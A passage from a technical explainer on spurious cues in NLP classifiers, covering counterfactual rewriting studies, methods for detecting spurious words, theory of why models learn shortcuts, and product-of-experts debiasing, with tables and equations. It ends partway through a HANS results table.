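| Amazon, balanced | 74.5 → 79.3 | 74.3 → 78.6 | 68.9 → 71.4 | – | 80.0 → 83.3 |
| Twitter | 61.2 → 66.5 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 79.3 → 82.9 |
| Twitter, balanced | 63.1 → 66.8 | 63.7 → 72.4 | 50.7 → 58.2 | – | 72.6 → 82.8 |
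| Yelp | 81.8 → 87.6 | 77.5 → 89.6 | 78.0 → 86.2 | 82.0 → 87.2 | 85.3 → 89.4 |
| Yelp, balanced | 81.9 → 85.6 | 82.3 → 86.3 | 72.0 → 73.7 | – | 84.3 → 86.6 |

The rewrites helped in every comparison but one, ELMo on Amazon. Most of the gains shrank once the test sets were balanced, with Naive Bayes's gain on Amazon falling from 15.7 points to 4.3. The remaining improvement is consistent, usually 2 to 5 points and larger on Twitter.

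In the follow-up, Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether the unedited words are the ones that fail to transfer. They replaced words in the training reviews with random ones. When they replaced everything the workers had edited, the SVM's accuracy fell by about 11 points on IMDb and 28.7 on Yelp. When they replaced everything else, its accuracy fell by about 10 points on IMDb but rose by 1.5 on Yelp. So the unedited words had helped the SVM with film reviews and slightly hurt it on Yelp. BERT's accuracy fell by 16.1 points on IMDb and 13.6 on Yelp when they replaced the unedited words. Either BERT had learned something from those words that also applies to Yelp, or the random words made its training text hard to use.

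Human rewriting is expensive, and the first study cost $10,778 for its two tasks. Later work such as *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) uses programs to do the rewriting.

### The same procedure on inference pairs

The study's other task was natural language inference. Kaushik and colleagues took 2,500 pairs from SNLI and had workers edit one sentence of each pair to fit each of the two other labels. In one version, workers edited the hypothesis, changing "Students are indoors", which follows from a premise about a lecture hall, to "Students are on the soccer field". In the other version, they edited the premise. For the hypothesis "He is fishing", they changed a premise about a man standing on a river bank to say that he stood there "with only a camera", which turned a neutral pair into a contradiction. Three other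 workers checked each pair, and the researchers dropped about 9% of the data.

A hypothesis-only Bi-LSTM trained on all of SNLI scored 69.0% on original test pairs and 15.4% on pairs with rewritten premises. The second score follows almost exactly from the first. Each hypothesis appears twice in the rewritten pairs, once with each of the two labels it did not originally have. The model is therefore wrong both times if it predicted the original label correctly, and right once if it did not. Its expected accuracy is half of its original 31% error rate, or 15.5%. The drop to 15.4% confirms that models that ignore the premise do poorly on the new pairs, but it adds nothing to what the 69.0% already showed about SNLI.

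The results for BERT, which read both sentences, are more informative:

| Training pairs | Original | Rewritten premise | Rewritten hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |
| 8,300 originals and rewrites | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |

Even when trained on 500,000 original pairs, BERT scored 36 points lower when the premise was rewritten. Training it on the 8,300 mixed pairs gave better results on rewritten premises than training on all of SNLI, but its score on original pairs was 4.3 points lower than with 8,300 original pairs. The Bi-LSTM trained on only the hypotheses of the rewritten pairs scored 32% to 35% on every test set, about the same as guessing. BERT's resilience to rewriting is therefore specific to sentiment, where irrelevant words reveal much less about the label than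 the hypotheses in SNLI do.

### How to tell "spielberg" from "refreshing"

Kaushik and colleagues had people separate opinions from everything else, one review at a time. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, tried to sort whole vocabularies with far less labor. One of their datasets, which they call IMDB, consists of 10,662 sentences from film reviews and is not the set of 50,000 reviews. They trained a linear classifier on it, and the words with the largest positive weights included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "animated" and "spielberg" (the director Steven Spielberg). "Seagal" (the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal) had a larger negative weight than "failure".

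They call a word genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to help determine the label. To estimate this without rewriting anything, they looked for natural near-duplicates. For each sentence $s$ containing a word $w$, they took up to five words on either side of $w$ and searched for the most similar context, as measured by BERT's representations, in a sentence $s^*$ that doesn't contain $w$. Positive sentences have the label $y = 1$ and negative ones $y = -1$. The estimated effect of the word is the average difference in label over the $N$ sentences that contain it:

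$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s:\, w \in s} \left(y_s - y_{s^*}\right)$$

For example, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence, and its closest match, which has "rare" in place of "refreshing", comes from a negative one. The pair adds 2 to the sum for "refreshing". A phrase ending "under the direction of spielberg" matches one ending "under the direction of kevin". Both come from positive sentences, so the pair adds nothing to the sum for "spielberg".

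The estimate depends on how similar the matched sentences are. If they are hardly similar, they are little better than a random sample, about half of which is positive, and any word that occurs mostly in positive sentences will seem to have an effect. "Spielberg" and some genuine words had similar values of $\tau_w$, but the genuine words had closer matches. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second classifier on 264 words that people had labeled as spurious or genuine. It classifies each word using $\tau_w$, several measures of match quality and the word's original weight.

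The classifier's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a random genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. It reached 0.78 on the film sentences, 0.66 on Amazon reviews of Kindle books, 0.82 on a dataset of toxic comments and 0.69 on one of toxic tweets. A version trained on words from the book reviews still reached 0.74 on the film sentences, and it correctly identified "spielberg", "russian" and "cinema" as spurious. The classifier is accurate enough to suggest words for a person to check, but too unreliable to decide on its own.

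Wang and Culotta then removed words from the sentiment classifier, starting with those most likely to be spurious. They tested it separately on sentences where a spurious word misleads, such as negative sentences that mention Spielberg, and on sentences where it helps. On the misleading sentences, performance rose by up to 20% for films and up to 30% for books. On the helpful sentences, it fell by about 20% in both datasets. Because there were more helpful sentences, combined performance gradually declined.

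### Where these cues come from

That decline reflects a difference between these cues and annotation artifacts. "Spielberg" predicts positive labels because people who review Spielberg's films tend to like them, not because anyone wrote the word to signal a label. A fresh sample of film reviews would probably show the same pattern. "Horror" may predict low scores because of who watches horror films or, as Kaushik and colleagues suggest in the follow-up, because genre is linked to production quality.

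IMDb's safeguards against cues from single films don't remove cues that several films share, such as a director, an actor or a genre. The dataset limits the number of reviews per film because reviews of the same film tend to have correlated ratings, according to its description on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. Ratings can also be correlated across films that share a director, an actor or a genre, and Spielberg can have films in both the training and the test half.

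Cues like these fail when the facts behind them change or when the classifier is used on reviews of something else. If Spielberg makes a bad film, a classifier that relies on his name will misjudge its reviews. An association between genre and sentiment in book reviews may well hold for audiobooks, but it is useless for kitchen appliances. Appliance reviews have their own cues. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) found that a BERT classifier trained on Amazon kitchen reviews gave high importance to brand names such as Cuisinart and Pyrex.

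### Do pretrained models use them too?

Anyone can read the weight of "horror" directly from a linear model. A pretrained network doesn't have a single weight for each word, so the evidence is less direct, and it suggests a smaller effect. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) rewrote 488 IMDb reviews themselves. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the rewrites, while people scored about 94% on both, so the rewrites weren't simply harder to understand. These results don't show whether genre words, names or subtle phrasing caused BERT's errors.

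To find spurious words, Wang and colleagues took the words to which a BERT classifier trained on SST-2 paid most attention, removed those that also mattered in Yelp reviews, and kept those that changed the model's accuracy when replaced by a synonym. Annotators judged only 32% of the top 50 candidates irrelevant to the sentiment. Masking the confirmed words during training barely changed accuracy on other kinds of review, from 87.4% to 87.7% on kitchen products and from 84.3% to 84.1% on electronics. This suggests that either BERT did not rely heavily on spurious words or the search missed the ones it relied on.

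Pretrained models do learn the association with Spielberg, however. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, report that 92% of the SST-2 training items containing "spielberg" are positive. They also compared how RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, represents the word before and after training on SST-2. Its nearest neighbors included "spiegel" and "goldberg" before training, and "exquisite" and "remarkable" afterwards. This comparison used the word in isolation, so it doesn't show how often the name changes the model's prediction for a full sentence.

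The largest effects come from cues that researchers planted. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) inserted one actor's name into some positive IMDb reviews and another's into some negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify them. With the names in 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on positive test reviews fell from 84% to 54% when they mentioned the actor linked to negative reviews. At 1%, the model misclassified every test review that contained the name linked to the opposite sentiment. The test reviews were short excerpts that offered limited evidence of sentiment besides the name, and GPT-2 averaged only 77% on them with the original names.

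Natural cues can be about as frequent as the planted ones. Some of the spurious words in Wang and Culotta's film sentences occur in about 20 positive sentences, or 0.2% of the data. But they also occur in a few negative ones, which makes them considerably weaker cues. When Eshuijs and colleagues put each name in 0.1% of the reviews, and 20% of those had the opposite label, accuracy on reviews with the wrong name fell by only 4%.

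## Why do models learn these cues when better evidence is in the text?

Standard training doesn't distinguish cues from genuine evidence, so if the genuine evidence in a text leaves some doubt about the label, a cue that reduces the doubt also lowers the loss. Exact results for linear classifiers show how much weight a cue gets, and why it can keep that weight even when the genuine evidence predicts the label perfectly. There is less theory for large networks, and most of what is known about them comes from experiments.

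### How cues outvote the genuine evidence

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a classifier that adds up votes. There are two equally common labels, and each feature of an input votes for one of them. One feature is genuine and the rest are cues. A feature votes correctly with probability $p$, which can differ between features, and their mistakes are independent once the label is fixed. With unlimited data, standard training of a linear classifier gives each vote the weight

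$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the classifier picks the label with the larger total. The weight depends only on how often the feature is right, so a cue gets as much weight as an equally reliable genuine feature.

Suppose the genuine feature is right 90% of the time and two cues are each right 80% of the time. The genuine feature then has a weight of 2.20, and each cue has a weight of 1.39. If one cue misleads and the other doesn't, the cues cancel and the classifier follows the genuine feature. If both mislead, their combined weight of 2.77 overrides the genuine feature's 2.20. The next table shows what the classifier gains and loses by using the cues.

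| Features used | Average loss | Accuracy on all texts | Accuracy when both cues mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine feature only | 0.325 | 90% | 90% |
| Genuine feature and one cue | 0.252 | 90% | 90% |
| Genuine feature and both cues | 0.193 | 92.8% | 0% |

Adding one cue changes no prediction, but it lowers the loss by more than a fifth because the classifier becomes more confident when the two features agree and less confident when they don't. Adding the second cue also raises accuracy. Both cues mislead in only 4% of texts, and although the classifier gets all of those wrong, the cues correct more errors in other texts than they add in these.

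By the same arithmetic, removing one cue can make some predictions worse. If the genuine feature is right only 75% of the time, its weight is 1.10. On a text where one cue misleads and the other helps, the two cues cancel and the genuine feature gives the right answer. Without the helpful cue, the misleading cue's weight of 1.39 exceeds the genuine feature's 1.10, and the answer is wrong. Alavi proves that removing a cue never lowers accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy, but it can lower accuracy on other groups.

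Real text breaks the independence assumption, since words like "romantic" and "comedy" tend to occur together. The additive rule may still be a good approximation for some networks. Alavi trained an image network to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four planted cues, each agreeing with the label 95% of the time. The network scored 99.2% on in-distribution images and 0% on the worst group. The sum of the effects of reversing each cue alone almost exactly predicted the network's accuracy when several were reversed at once ($R^2 = 0.996$).

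### Cues can keep their weight when the genuine evidence is perfect

By this formula, a feature that is always right has infinite weight, so no cue could outweigh it. A careful reader can work out most labels in these benchmarks from the text, so the genuine evidence should predict the labels almost perfectly. One explanation for why models still use cues is that many different classifiers can fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that lowers the loss, is more likely to find some of them than others.

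*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds on a known result about linear classifiers. If some linear classifier can label every training example correctly, standard training moves towards the max-margin classifier. This is the classifier with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favor of its correct label.

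Keeping a classifier's weights small favors features that take large values. Suppose the genuine feature is always 1 or −1, a cue is always 2 or −2, and both always point to the correct label in the training data. A classifier that uses only the genuine feature needs a weight of 1 to give a positive example a score of 1. Weights of 0.2 on the genuine feature and 0.4 on the cue give the same score, $0.2 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1$, but their squares sum to 0.2 instead of 1. This is the max-margin solution, since Alavi shows that in such cases the weights are proportional to the sizes of the features. If the cue points the wrong way on a positive example at test time, the score is $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, and the classifier is wrong even though the genuine feature still points to the correct label.

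This example depends on the cue never failing in training. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that with one genuine feature and one cue, the max-margin classifier ignores the cue once there are counterexamples, however rare. With weights $g$ and $c$, it must then satisfy both $g + 2c \geq 1$ and $g - 2c \geq 1$, and the smallest weights that do so are $g = 1$ and $c = 0$. Most real cues have counterexamples, so something else must explain why models still rely on these cues.

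One possibility is that the model memorises the counterexamples. Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 features. One feature was always right, a cue ten times as large was right 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. The classifier labelled all the training examples correctly, but on new examples where the cue was right only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. It had used the cue for the roughly 900 training examples where the cue worked and fitted the rest using their random noise.

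Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier relies more on the cue than on the perfect feature if counterexamples make up less than a tenth of the data, there are many noise features for each counterexample, and the cue is large enough. This can happen even when the classifier has fewer parameters than training examples.

Nagarajan and colleagues give a related explanation that doesn't need an unusually large cue. In two image datasets, they found that fitting more examples with the genuine features takes larger weights, perhaps because larger samples contain more hard cases. It's therefore cheaper to use the cue for the majority and genuine features for the few exceptions. Let $N_{\text{all}}$ be the size of the weights needed to fit all the data without the cue, and $N_{\text{min}}$ the size needed to fit only the counterexamples. For a cue with values 1 and −1, they prove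 that the cue's weight is at least

$$1 - 2\sqrt{N_{\text{min}}/N_{\text{all}}}$$

For example, if $N_{\text{min}}$ is 4% of $N_{\text{all}}$, the cue's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue then lowers a score by at least 1.2, which is enough to turn a score of 1 into a wrong answer.

Even where the max-margin classifier gives the cue no weight, training may stop long before reaching that classifier. At the start of training, every example has about the same influence, so the weight on a cue that is right 90% of the time grows at a relative rate of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, compared with 1 for a perfect feature of the same size. Later steps should reduce the cue's share of the score, but they get smaller as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this share shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. At that rate, the share at step 1,000 would not halve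 until about step 1,000,000.

To check this effect in neural networks, researchers built image datasets in which a cue agreed with the label exactly half the time. They then copied the agreeing examples until those outnumbered the others ten to one. Copies don't change which classifier has the maximum margin, but networks trained with them relied more on the cue than networks trained without them.

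### Why simple features win in neural networks

When a simple feature and a more complex one both predict the label, a neural network may learn only the simple one, even though it can learn features that no linear classifier can, such as whether two sentences are compatible. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made artificial data in which each example was a list of 50 numbers. Each number alone determined the label perfectly. One was simple, because a single cut-off separated the two labels. For each of the others, the labels alternated across five bands, so separating them took four cut-offs.

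The networks used only the simple number. When Shah and colleagues scrambled it, performance dropped to chance, while scrambling all the others had no effect. The same was true of a large network given 249 complex numbers and one simple one. The networks could learn to use the complex numbers, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was missing.

In another version, with seven bands, the simple number predicted the label only 95% of the time, while the complex ones still predicted it perfectly. The networks still ignored the complex ones and scored about 95%. The loss alone can't explain this, because using a complex number would have lowered it further. Shah and colleagues proved that the effect occurs in a network with one hidden layer, on data with one simple and one three-band feature. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023)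 later defined the bias rigorously for such networks. The evidence for deeper networks is experimental.

Annotation artifacts are simple in roughly this sense, because a model can spot "nobody" from one word but needs both sentences to recognize a contradiction. If simplicity matters in text too, a small model should learn the cues and little else. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, trained TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters to BERT's 110 million, on MultiNLI. It scored 67% on MultiNLI but only 0.4% on the HANS pairs that are not entailments, where BERT scored 27%. They also examined 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. In 43% it had predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation, and in another 43% it had predicted entailment for a pair with high lexical overlap.

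How simple a feature is for a model depends on what the model learned in pretraining. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) describes experiments by Lovering and colleagues on how much training data a model needs before it relies on the relevant feature instead of a spurious one. The amount depended on how easily each feature could be extracted from the model's representations. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar effect when language models learn from rewards instead of labeled examples.

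### Easy cues come first

Models also tend to learn cues early in training. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, added a digit representing a label to the hypothesis in 30% of MultiNLI's training pairs. The digit matched the correct label in 60% to 90% of those pairs, depending on the experiment. Early in training, BERT scored about 100% on test pairs where the digit was always right and almost 0% on pairs where it was always wrong. A digit is an unusually easy cue, so models may not learn natural cues so distinctly before the rest of the task.

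*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a version of this for a small network. Each example is a list of values that are 1 or −1, and the label depends on whether the first two are equal or different. Neither of those two values predicts the label on its own. Eisenstein's imaginary reviews have the same structure, because "great" is positive after "was" and negative after "wasn't". The third value is a cue that usually equals the label, and the remaining values are noise.

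The network learns the cue first because the cue is correlated with the label by itself, so its weights grow exponentially almost from the beginning. The weights for the genuine pattern also grow, but from a much smaller base. Once the network uses the cue to classify most examples confidently, those examples have little loss left, so little remains to drive learning of the genuine pattern. If counterexamples are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% on those where it's wrong, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the pattern if there were no cue.

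The proof requires the share of counterexamples to shrink towards zero as the lists get longer. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with more counterexamples, the network eventually learned the genuine pattern in separate neurons, while the neurons that had learned the cue kept it.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found the same two groups of neurons in experiments with a wider range of artificial patterns. The simpler or more reliable the cue, the longer the network took to learn the genuine feature. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the network eventually learned the genuine feature perfectly, even when the cue agreed with the label 99% of the time. But when both features consisted of a series of steps from easy to hard, the network learned them at the same time, which is a problem for debiasing methods that assume the network learns the cue first.

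### Pretraining helps models learn from rare counterexamples

The proofs above cover linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer, all on artificial data. Nobody has proved that BERT learns cues for the same reasons, but experiments suggest that rare counterexamples matter a great deal for BERT too. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained several models on MultiNLI for up to 20 epochs (passes through the data). The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five random seeds.

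| Model | Text used in pretraining | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base architecture, no pretraining | none | 67.9 | 49.9 |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 |

Pretraining on more text might help models handle sentence structure, but Tu and colleagues found that the models also need counterexamples in the inference data. They counted 727 training pairs in MultiNLI in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but doesn't entail it. (The HANS paper reports only 261, probably because it used a different method of matching words.) Tu and colleagues then removed non-entailment pairs, starting with those with the highest lexical overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models did little better than chance on HANS. Removing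 the same number of pairs at random made no difference.

The pretrained models had learned from the exceptions in the training data, and they followed the cue when those exceptions were absent. They also learned the exceptions slowly. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples stopped improving after about five epochs, but its accuracy on high-overlap pairs that are not entailments kept improving until about the tenth. Stopping training when the usual test score levels off therefore produces a model that relies more on lexical overlap than one trained longer.

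Pretraining didn't help with every kind of exception. In Quora Question Pairs, a dataset for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, questions with the same words usually have the same meaning. One exception is the pair "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The training data has 247 such exceptions. On a test set with many pairs like this, BERT-base scored 36.1%, compared with 40.6% for the same architecture without pretraining.

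These exceptions seem harder to learn. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of each kind, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but rose slowly to around 90% on the question pairs. HANS sentences come from a few templates and average 9.2 words, compared with 20.7 for the question pairs. A few hundred counterexamples can therefore be enough for one cue but far too few for another.

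### The same training can give very different models

Chance also affects how much a model relies on a cue. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) describes training BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final layer, which chooses the label. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI.

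On HANS pairs that break the lexical overlap rule, the runs scored between 5% and 55%, averaging 28%. On pairs that swap subject and object, they scored between 0% and 66%, so the original HANS result of 0% was at the bottom of the range. Other failures were more consistent across runs. No run got more than 4% right on passives where the hypothesis doesn't follow, or more than 14% on pairs that break the subsequence rule.

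McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many low points that are about equally good for MultiNLI, and that small random differences determine which one a run reaches. Later work supports this. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) compared pairs of trained models by measuring the loss along a straight line between their weights. Two models are in the same basin if the loss stays low along that line, and in different basins if it rises. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) summarises the result for the 100 BERTs: those that did relatively well on the lexical overlap pairs were in one basin, and those that ignored word order were in another.

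This variation makes it risky to judge a debiasing method from a single run. The standard deviation between runs on the lexical overlap pairs was 12 percentage points, so a method could appear to gain 10 points on them by luck.

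## How does training with a bias model in a product of experts work?

Models learn spurious cues in standard training because using them lowers the loss. To remove this incentive, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, trained a small bias model to predict the label from the cues alone, and then trained the main model in combination with it. The bias model already supplies what the cues reveal about the label, so the main model can lower the loss only slightly by learning them too.

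The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the bias model on features that carry the cues but aren't enough to do the task properly, then freeze it. For HANS, Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier with features that measure lexical overlap, such as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise.
2. For each training example, multiply the two models' probabilities label by label, and rescale the results so that they sum to one.
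3. Compute the cross-entropy loss on these combined probabilities, and adjust only the main model to lower it.
4. Discard the bias model and test the main model alone.

If the main model gives label $y$ the probability $p_y$ and the bias model gives it $b_y$, the combined probability is

$$\hat{p}_y = \frac{p_y\, b_y}{\sum_k p_k\, b_k}$$

where the sum runs over all the labels.

### Why multiply the probabilities?

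The formula follows from one assumption. Split a text into the cue $c$ and everything else, $r$, and suppose that the two are independent once the label is fixed. Among contradictions, for example, whether the hypothesis contains "no" would have nothing to do with what the rest of the pair says. Then

$$P(y \mid c, r) \;\propto\; P(y \mid r)\,P(c \mid y, r) \;=\; P(y \mid r)\,P(c \mid y) \;\propto\; P(y \mid r)\,\frac{P(y \mid c)}{P(y)}$$

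where $\propto$ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every label". The first step is Bayes' rule, the second uses the independence assumption, and the third is Bayes' rule again.

The left side is what a model learns from standard training on the whole text. The bias model learns $P(y \mid c)$, and the main model should learn $P(y \mid r)$. Training a model on $r$ directly is usually impossible, because the cue can't be removed from a text without changing the rest. But if one factor of the product is fixed at $P(y \mid c)$, the main model minimizes the loss by learning the other factor.

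Clark and colleagues left out $P(y)$ because the three labels in MultiNLI are about equally common. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) put it back in their follow-up, *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, because multiplying the predictions of two models that have both learned the label frequencies would count those frequencies twice.

In Alavi's vote-counting classifier, standard training gave the genuine feature a weight of 2.20 and each of the two cues a weight of 1.39. A bias model that uses only the cues also gives them 1.39 each. Multiplying the two models' probabilities adds their weighted votes, so the main model does best with a weight of 2.20 on the genuine feature and zero on each cue. On its own, the main model then behaves like the classifier that used only the genuine feature, and it is as accurate on texts where both cues mislead as on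 any other text.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothesis contains a cue for contradiction. The bias model gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The main model has just started training and gives each label a probability of one third. Multiplying each of the bias model's probabilities by one third and rescaling leaves them unchanged, so the combined probabilities are also 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05.

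The main model computes a score for each label, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. In a product of experts, the gradient on the correct label's logit is one minus the combined probability that the main and bias models give that label. This gradient determines how strongly the example raises the logit.

| Correct label | Loss, standard training | Loss, product | Gradient, standard training | Gradient, product |
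|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 1.099 | 0.105 | 0.667 | 0.10 |
| Entailment | 1.099 | 3.00 | 0.667 | 0.95 |

An example hardly changes the main model when the cue points to the correct label, but changes it more than it would in standard training when the cue points to the wrong one.

Suppose the bias model's probabilities are accurate, so that 100 examples with this cue include 90 contradictions, 5 entailments and 5 neutral pairs. In standard training, the 90 contradictions raise the score for contradiction by 0.667 each, or 60 in total, and the other ten lower it by 0.333 each, or 3.3. The model therefore learns the cue quickly. In the product, the 90 contradictions raise the score by only 0.10 each, while the other ten lower it by 0.90 each. Both totals are 9, so they cancel, and training does not push the main model to associate the cue with contradiction.

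The totals cancel only if the bias model's confidence is accurate. If it gave contradiction 0.97 instead of 0.90, the increases would total 2.7 and the decreases 9.7, and the main model would start to treat the cue as evidence against contradiction. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* that debiasing gets worse as such errors grow beyond a certain size. They also give a general formula for the probabilities that the main model ends up with if it fits the training data as well as possible:

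$$p_y \;\propto\; \frac{P(y \mid x)}{b_y}$$

Here $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the label given the whole text $x$, including the cue.

This division helps explain why debiased models usually lose some accuracy on in-distribution data. Suppose there are only two labels, and the whole text makes contradiction 80% likely, but the bias model gives it 90% because of the cue. The ratios are $0.8/0.9$ for contradiction and $0.2/0.1$ for the other label, so the main model gives contradiction only 31%. It therefore predicts the other label, which is wrong for 80% of such texts in the original dataset.

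### When the cue isn't independent of the rest

In real text, the independence assumption often fails. To study this, Clark and colleagues planted a cue in MultiNLI by adding a 0, 1 or 2, standing for the three labels, to the start of each hypothesis. The bias model saw only this digit, and the main model was a recurrent network that read everything. They built three versions of the training data:

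- **Indicator:** the digit matches the correct label 80% of the time.
- **Excluder:** the digit matches the correct label only 3% of the time, so it usually rules out one label.
- **Dependent:** a second digit, at the end of the hypothesis, shows whether the first one is reliable. In 80% of examples the last digit is 0, and the first digit matches the label 90% of the time. In the other 20% the last digit is 1, and the first digit is random.

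Each cell in the next table shows accuracy on out-of-distribution test data, where the planted cue is randomized, followed by accuracy on in-distribution data. The reweighting method multiplies each example's loss by $1 - b_y$, where $y$ is the correct label, so examples that the bias model gets right count for less. The last row comes from a model trained on data with a random cue.

| Training method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
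|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 / 86.5 | 68.1 / 83.6 | 63.2 / 87.9 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 / 82.7 | 70.4 / 83.3 | 69.8 / 85.5 |
| Product | 76.3 / 81.3 | 77.3 / 80.4 | 71.9 / 85.0 |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3 / 81.4 | 77.8 / 78.9 | 75.8 / 77.7 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 76.8 / 77.7 | 77.9 / 78.6 | 75.8 / 76.7 |
| Random cue in training | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 |

A model that ignored the planted cue would score about the same on both kinds of data. On Indicator, the difference is 17 points with standard training and 5 with the product of experts, so the product removes most of the reliance on the cue.

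Reweighting barely helps on Excluder. The bias model rules out one label and gives the other two about 0.5 each, whichever is correct, so nearly every example gets a weight of about 0.5. Nearly equal weights leave the cue about as predictive as before. The product avoids this problem because it uses the bias model's probabilities for all three labels, not only the correct one.

On Dependent, the product still leaves a difference of 13 points. The first digit matches the label in about 79% of all training examples, so the bias model gives the matching label a probability of about 0.79, even when the last digit is 1 and the first digit is unrelated to the label. The main model sees both digits and learns to cancel this mistake by lowering the probability of the label that the first digit stands for, which becomes an error once the bias model is removed. By Xiong and colleagues' formula, the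 main model would give that label only about 6% if it had no other information. Clark and colleagues measured an average of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give 33%.

Their solution, the learned-mixin, lets the main model decide how much the bias model counts for each example:

$$\hat{p}_y \;\propto\; p_y\; b_y^{\,g(x)}$$

The exponent $g(x)$ is computed from the main model's last hidden layer and can't be negative. When $g(x) = 1$, the method is the ordinary product of experts, and when $g(x) = 0$, the bias model has no effect.

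On Dependent, the network learned to set $g$ to almost exactly 0 when the first digit was random and to about 1.9 on average when it was informative. An exponent above 1 makes the bias model more confident, which makes sense because the informative digits are right 90% of the time, not 79%. The main model no longer had to correct anything, and the average probability of the label the random digit stood for rose to 34.5%.

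### The entropy penalty and how it was tuned

The learned-mixin can undo the debiasing, because the main model can set $g$ to 0 for every example and learn the cue itself. Training is then standard again. On one reading-comprehension dataset, $g$ fell to an average of 0.13. To prevent this, Clark and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

$$R = w\, H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(g(x) \log b)\big)$$

The softmax function rescales the powers $b_y^{\,g(x)}$ so that they sum to one, and $H$ is the entropy of the result, which is highest when all labels are equally likely. If the bias model gives 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 1.10 at $g = 0$, 0.39 at $g = 1$ and 0.04 at $g = 2$. The penalty therefore encourages a larger $g$, and $w$ sets its strength. With the penalty, the average $g$ on the reading-comprehension dataset rose to 5.16.

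The method's best scores depend on a good choice of the penalty weight $w$. Choosing it fairly requires development data with a shift similar but not identical to the one in the test data, and none of Clark and colleagues' datasets had any. They followed earlier work and chose $w$ on the test sets, which they call an important caveat. The scores with the penalty are therefore probably better than anyone could expect on an unseen shift. Their values of $w$ range from 0.005 to 2.0, so there is no obvious default. The ordinary product and the learned-mixin without the penalty don't have this setting.

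### Results on HANS

The next table gives BERT's accuracy after training on MultiNLI, averaged over eight runs. Each figure in the two middle columns is the average of the scores Clark and colleagues report for the three overlap rules.

| Training method | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | HANS, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.24 | 98.4 | 26.4 | 62.40 |
| Reweighting | 83.54 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 69.19 |
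| Product | 82.97 | 64.7 | 71.2 | 67.92 |
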